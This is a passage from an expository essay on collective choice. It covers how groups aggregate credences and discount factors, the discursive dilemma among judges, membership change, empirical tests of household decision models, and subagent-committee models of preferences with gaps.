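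Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, shows how to avoid the mismatch by combining credences geometrically. For a single claim like S, this means multiplying the partners' odds and taking the square root. Nora's odds on S are 9 to 1 and Omar's are 1 to 9, so the group's are even. After the evidence, their odds are 36 to 1 and 4 to 9, so the group's are √(36 × 4/9) = 4 to 1, a credence of 0.8. Dietrich proves that, given continuity and a weak Pareto condition, a group can both maximise expected utility and update by conditionalization only if it combines utilities by a weighted sum and credences geometrically. A group that did this would still reject the project.

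Some difficulties arise even when the members have the same beliefs. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) proves that a variant of the Pareto principle for incomplete preferences can conflict with respecting the members' tastes even if they all share a single set of probability functions, such as an agent facing Ellsberg's urn might have.

### A group of patient and impatient people

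Members who agree about the facts can still value the future differently. *Collective Dynamic Choice* (Jackson and Yariv, 2011) cites Martin Browning's estimate from Canadian data that the wife of a 65-year-old man can expect to live about 50% longer than he will, which gives her more reason to save than he has.

Suppose one partner multiplies the value of a reward by 0.9 for each period of delay, and the other multiplies it by 0.5. Both discount exponentially, so neither will reverse a plan. The group gives them equal weight and maximises the sum of their discounted utilities.

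| Reward | Patient partner (0.9) | Impatient partner (0.5) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 now | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| 12.5 next period | 11.25 | 6.25 | 17.5 |
| 10 in period 10 | 3.487 | 0.010 | 3.50 |
| 12.5 in period 11 | 3.923 | 0.006 | 3.93 |

The group prefers 10 now to 12.5 next period, but it also prefers 12.5 in period 11 to 10 in period 10. When period 10 arrives, the group will face the same choice as in the first two rows and take the 10 it had planned to refuse. The impatient partner cares so little about distant rewards that the patient partner effectively decides between them. Once the rewards are close, the impatient partner's objection to waiting outweighs the patient partner's wish to wait.

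Jackson and Yariv calculate that a large group with discount factors spread evenly between 0 and 1 values a reward at its size divided by one plus the delay. This is the same hyperbolic formula as for the agent who changed her mind on day 7. An economist who estimated a single discounting formula for this group might conclude that people are time-inconsistent, although every member is consistent.

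A group with a single average discount factor would be consistent, but it would sometimes reject what all its members want. In the table below, adapted from Jackson and Yariv's examples, three people with discount factors of 0, 0.5 and 1 compare payments over three periods.

| Payments | Discount factor 0 | Discount factor 0.5 | Discount factor 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P: 10, 10, 10 | 10 | 17.5 | 30 |
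| Q: 11, 4, 16 | 11 | 17 | 31 |
| R: 12, 4, 13 | 12 | 17.25 | 29 |

A group of only the first and third people would have an average discount factor of 0.5. It would choose P over Q, although both members prefer Q. Jackson and Yariv prove that if members have different discount factors, any smooth group utility function that is time-consistent and respects unanimous preferences must use one member's discount factor. If no two members share a discount factor, the member whose factor is used is a dictator.

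Majority voting among all three people still doesn't give the group a consistent ranking. Q beats P with the votes of the first and third, R beats Q with the votes of the first and second, and P beats R with the votes of the second and third.

Jackson and Yariv also ran an experiment in which participants chose streams of payments for other people. Coloured tokens represented the periods, so a recipient with a discount factor of 0.9 got 1 cent for a blue token, 0.9 cents for a red one and 0.81 cents for a grey one. About three-quarters of the participants favoured earlier payments more strongly when they were immediate, and fewer than 2% were time-consistent. The participants' own impatience can't have directly caused this, because no payment was actually delayed, but the design also leaves out much of what makes real groups argue about the future.

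### Can the weights change?

Millner and Heal (2016), in *Collective Intertemporal Choice*, reply that Jackson and Yariv use "time consistency" to mean both that a group carries out its plans and that it evaluates the future in the same way whatever the date. A group whose members have different discount factors can carry out its plans if it gives up the second requirement.

To do so, the group must multiply each member's weight by that member's discount factor every period and then rescale the weights so they add up to 1. The two partners start with 0.5 each. By period 10, the patient partner has a weight of 0.997 and the impatient one 0.003. The group now values 12.5 next period at about 11.2, so it waits, as it had planned.

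Millner and Heal give an example in which it is reasonable for the impatient partner to lose almost all influence, even though this seems unfair. Twins called Ada and Bertha inherit a fortune at sixty, and a planner divides it equally. Ada is impatient and spends her share much faster. If the planner gave the sisters equal weight again ten years later, the planner would want to give some of Bertha's money to Ada. If the planner lets the weights change, she leaves Bertha's savings alone. Ada has less influence over what remains because she has already had more of what she wanted.

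This defence works best when the group's members stay the same. Millner and Heal acknowledge that a group may be more likely to evaluate the future afresh when one generation replaces another. Someone who joins the shop in period 10 has enjoyed none of the early spending, so that spending doesn't justify giving her a small weight.

### Three judges and the discursive dilemma

Groups also have to make judgments that are consistent with each other. Suppose a court must decide whether someone is liable for breach of contract. By law, he is liable if and only if he had a duty not to do something and did it.

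| | Did he have the duty? | Did he do it? | Is he liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Judge 3 | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge follows the law, but most judges accept each of the two conditions for liability, and most deny that the defendant is liable. The philosopher Philip Pettit called this kind of problem the discursive dilemma. The court can vote on the two conditions and infer that the defendant is liable, or it can vote directly on liability and find that he isn't.

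Voting on the premises can favour either side. Pettit's essay *Groups with Minds of Their Own* describes an appeal in which a retrial is required if the original trial used inadmissible evidence or a forced confession. One judge accepts only the first ground, another accepts only the second, and the third accepts neither. Two judges therefore favour a retrial, but each ground has only one vote, so the appellant loses if the court votes on the premises.

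In 2002, Pettit and Christian List proved that other methods besides majority voting have this problem. Suppose a group must judge two independent claims and whether both are true. No method can always produce complete and consistent judgments if it must accept any combination of views from members who are each consistent, treat all members equally, and decide each claim by the same rule, using only the members' views on that claim. The cycle over shop premises has the same structure if we treat "A is better than B", "B is better than C" and "A is better than C" as the claims.

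List and Pettit argue that a group can be an agent if it stops deciding every issue by majority vote. It might vote on premises and accept what follows, or keep its earlier judgments and require new ones to fit them. It will then sometimes hold views that most of its members reject, as the court does when it finds the man liable. *What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency* reports that List and Pettit base their case for the autonomy of groups on this point, and that they conclude groups can bear responsibility for what they do.

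If a group stays consistent by keeping its earlier judgments, its views can depend on the order in which it considers the issues. A court that settles the duty first, the action second and liability last will find the man liable. If it settles liability second and the action last, it will have to conclude that he didn't do it, although two judges think he did.

Critics of List and Pettit point out that members can manipulate the procedure. Judge 2 wants the man to escape liability and knows that the court will vote on the premises. He could pretend to believe that the man didn't do it. Two judges would then reject that premise, and the man would not be liable. Someone who explained the verdict by the court's beliefs would miss that Judge 2's pretense produced it.

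The dilemma is also less severe for credences than for yes-or-no judgments. If the court gives each judge's opinion a probability of 1/3, it has a credence of 2/3 that the man had the duty, 2/3 that he did the act, and 1/3 that both are true. These credences are coherent, and the inconsistency appears only when the court rounds each credence to a yes or a no, much as Goldstein's language model became incoherent by giving its most probable answer to each question. A group that only has to act can avoid rounding and maximise expected utility with its credences, but a court has to give a verdict and usually its reasons.

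### Does a change of members end the agent?

Courts and companies replace their members but keep their names, debts and past decisions. The mathematics of voting doesn't show whether they remain the same agent. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, a rule for combining votes is defined for a fixed set of people, so majority rule among two people is a different mathematical object from majority rule among three.

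Suppose the shop adds up its partners' utilities to decide whether to open on Sundays. Opening is worth 2 to Nora, 1 to Omar and −5 to Petra, a total of −2, so the shop stays closed. Petra then retires and sells her share to Quinn, to whom opening is worth 1. The total is now 4, so the shop opens. The shop's preference has changed, although nobody has learned anything or changed their mind.

A landlord could profit from this by charging the shop in Petra's last week to add a clause to the lease forbidding Sunday trading, then charging it again in Quinn's first week to remove the clause. The shop has paid twice for nothing if it is one agent, but if each set of partners is a separate agent, neither has acted against its own preferences. The same question came up about a single person when Alice traded on Monday and Tuesday.

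A group can keep the same preferences when its members change. The partners could choose a successor who shares Petra's values, or their partnership agreement could forbid Sunday trading whoever owns the shop. On List and Pettit's account, a group is an agent largely because of how it forms its judgments and keeps them consistent, and new members can take over that procedure along with the judgments already made. A group can therefore survive the replacement of every member, as England has in Parfit's example. But for an economist to predict the group's choices with one utility function, its members' values, their weights, or the rules that bind them must also stay much the same.

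### What household spending reveals

Economists have tested whether households behave like single agents. The unitary model treats a household as one decision maker maximising one utility function within a budget. The collective model gives each member a utility function and assumes only that they reach an efficient result, meaning that no other affordable choice would make one member better off without making another worse off.

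Researchers test the unitary model by checking a household's purchases for the same kind of conflict that Choi and colleagues looked for in the choices of Dutch adults. In *The Collective Model of Household Consumption*, Cherchye, De Rock and Vermeulen (2007) worked out a similar test for the collective model. It uses only prices and the quantities a household buys, so researchers don't need to observe who consumed what.

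Cherchye and colleagues later applied these tests to households in the Russia Longitudinal Monitoring Survey. Because the survey follows the same households over time, they could test each household separately and didn't have to assume that similar households had the same tastes. The data were inconsistent with the unitary model but not with the general collective model. This is stronger evidence against the unitary model than for the collective one, which is harder to refute because it allows far more patterns of spending.

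Using Canadian data, Martin Browning and Pierre-André Chiappori found in 1998 that couples' spending violated a condition that the unitary model implies, but single people's spending didn't. This suggests that the violation comes from having a second decision maker, rather than from people in general failing to maximise utility.

Who receives the money also seems to matter. In the late 1970s, the British government replaced a tax allowance that mostly went to fathers with a child benefit that it paid to mothers. Shelly Lundberg, Robert Pollak and Terence Wales found that families then spent more on women's and children's clothing relative to men's. A household with a single fixed utility function should spend the same total income the same way, whoever receives it. The shift in spending makes sense if the household maximises a weighted sum of its members' utilities and a member's weight grows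 with the income she controls.

Some households don't even reach an efficient result. Christopher Udry compared plots in Burkina Faso where members of the same household grew the same crop in the same year. Plots that women controlled received less labour and fertiliser and produced less than similar plots that men controlled. These households could have grown more by moving some of these resources to the women's plots.

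Researchers have also tested whether households are consistent over time. Millner and Heal criticise a 2014 study by Abi Adams and colleagues because its test requires household members to have the same discount factor and fixed weights in the household's decisions. A couple who carried out every plan they made could fail the test if one of them was more patient and gained influence over the years.

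### A committee of subagents

One can also model a single mind as a group. Pettigrew treats a changing person as a collection of selves, and John Wentworth has proposed modeling a system as subagents, each with its own utility function.

His starting point was financial markets. In *Why Subagents?*, he argued that a market of traders who each maximise utility can be impossible to exploit and still have no utility function of its own. The market's preferences have gaps because what it will accept depends on what its traders already hold. He used pizza toppings to illustrate the idea. Suppose two subagents must both agree to any change:

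| Pizza | First subagent | Second subagent |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1 | 1 |
| Mushroom | 2 | 3 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |

If the committee has a plain pizza, it will accept either topping. If it has mushroom, the second subagent vetoes switching to pepperoni, and if it has pepperoni, the first vetoes switching to mushroom, so the committee keeps whichever topping it gets first. No series of trades can leave it with something it likes less than what it started with, because both subagents must approve every trade.

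Wentworth showed that a committee of this kind can represent any consistent preferences with gaps. Each subagent has one utility function from the set that represents those preferences. For the woman with offers in Lisbon and Oslo, the committee would have one subagent for her career and another for her family.

Wentworth and David Lorell later came to doubt that such a committee would stay as it was. In *Why Not Subagents?*, they argue that the subagents would gain by making agreements that fill the gaps in the committee's preferences. Suppose the committee will get one of two equally likely offers:

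| | First subagent | Second subagent |
|---|---|---|
| Offer 1 | +10 | −1 |
| Offer 2 | −1 | +10 |
| Veto whatever comes | 0 | 0 |
| Agree in advance to accept either | 4.5 expected | 4.5 expected |

Without an agreement, one of the subagents will veto whichever offer arrives. If they agree beforehand to accept either offer, each expects to gain 4.5. The committee then behaves like a single agent that maximises the sum of the two utilities, as we would expect from Harsanyi's theorem.

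In a comment on *Why Not Subagents?*, Thornley objects that this argument considers only one way of choosing with incomplete preferences, which he calls a myopic veto rule. Suppose the woman has the Lisbon offer and can swap it for Oslo, and then swap Oslo for Lisbon plus €100. Under the veto rule she refuses Oslo, because it is worse for her career, and never gets the €100. Someone who looked ahead would make both swaps, without having to decide whether Lisbon is better than Oslo.

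The same reply works for the two offers if the committee is one agent with two concerns. Accepting either offer is a better plan by both utility functions. When offer 1 arrives, the agent has no preference between accepting and refusing it, so it can carry out the plan without acting against any preference or permanently filling the preference gap. But if the subagents are separate agents with interests of their own, the second one would rather refuse offer 1 when it arrives, so it needs a binding agreement or at least a reason to keep its word.

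Such agreements can be hard to reach because the subagents may disagree about how to share the gains, or may need a lot of resources to write and enforce a contract. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that, under fairly general conditions, a buyer and a seller who each have private information about what a good is worth to them will sometimes fail to make a trade that would benefit both.

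Subagents with different beliefs might reach an agreement and still not become a single expected-utility agent. Suppose they disagree about S as Nora and Omar did, and are bargaining over their weight in later decisions. Both would accept a contract that gives Nora 90% of the weight if S turns out to be true and Omar 90% if it is false. Each expects to have 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 10% = 82% of the weight on average, which is better than an equal share. The AI researcher Andrew Critch showed in 2017 that efficient agreements between parties with different beliefs generally work this way, giving more weight over time to whoever has predicted events better. To an observer, the committee's values would appear to change when it learned about S.
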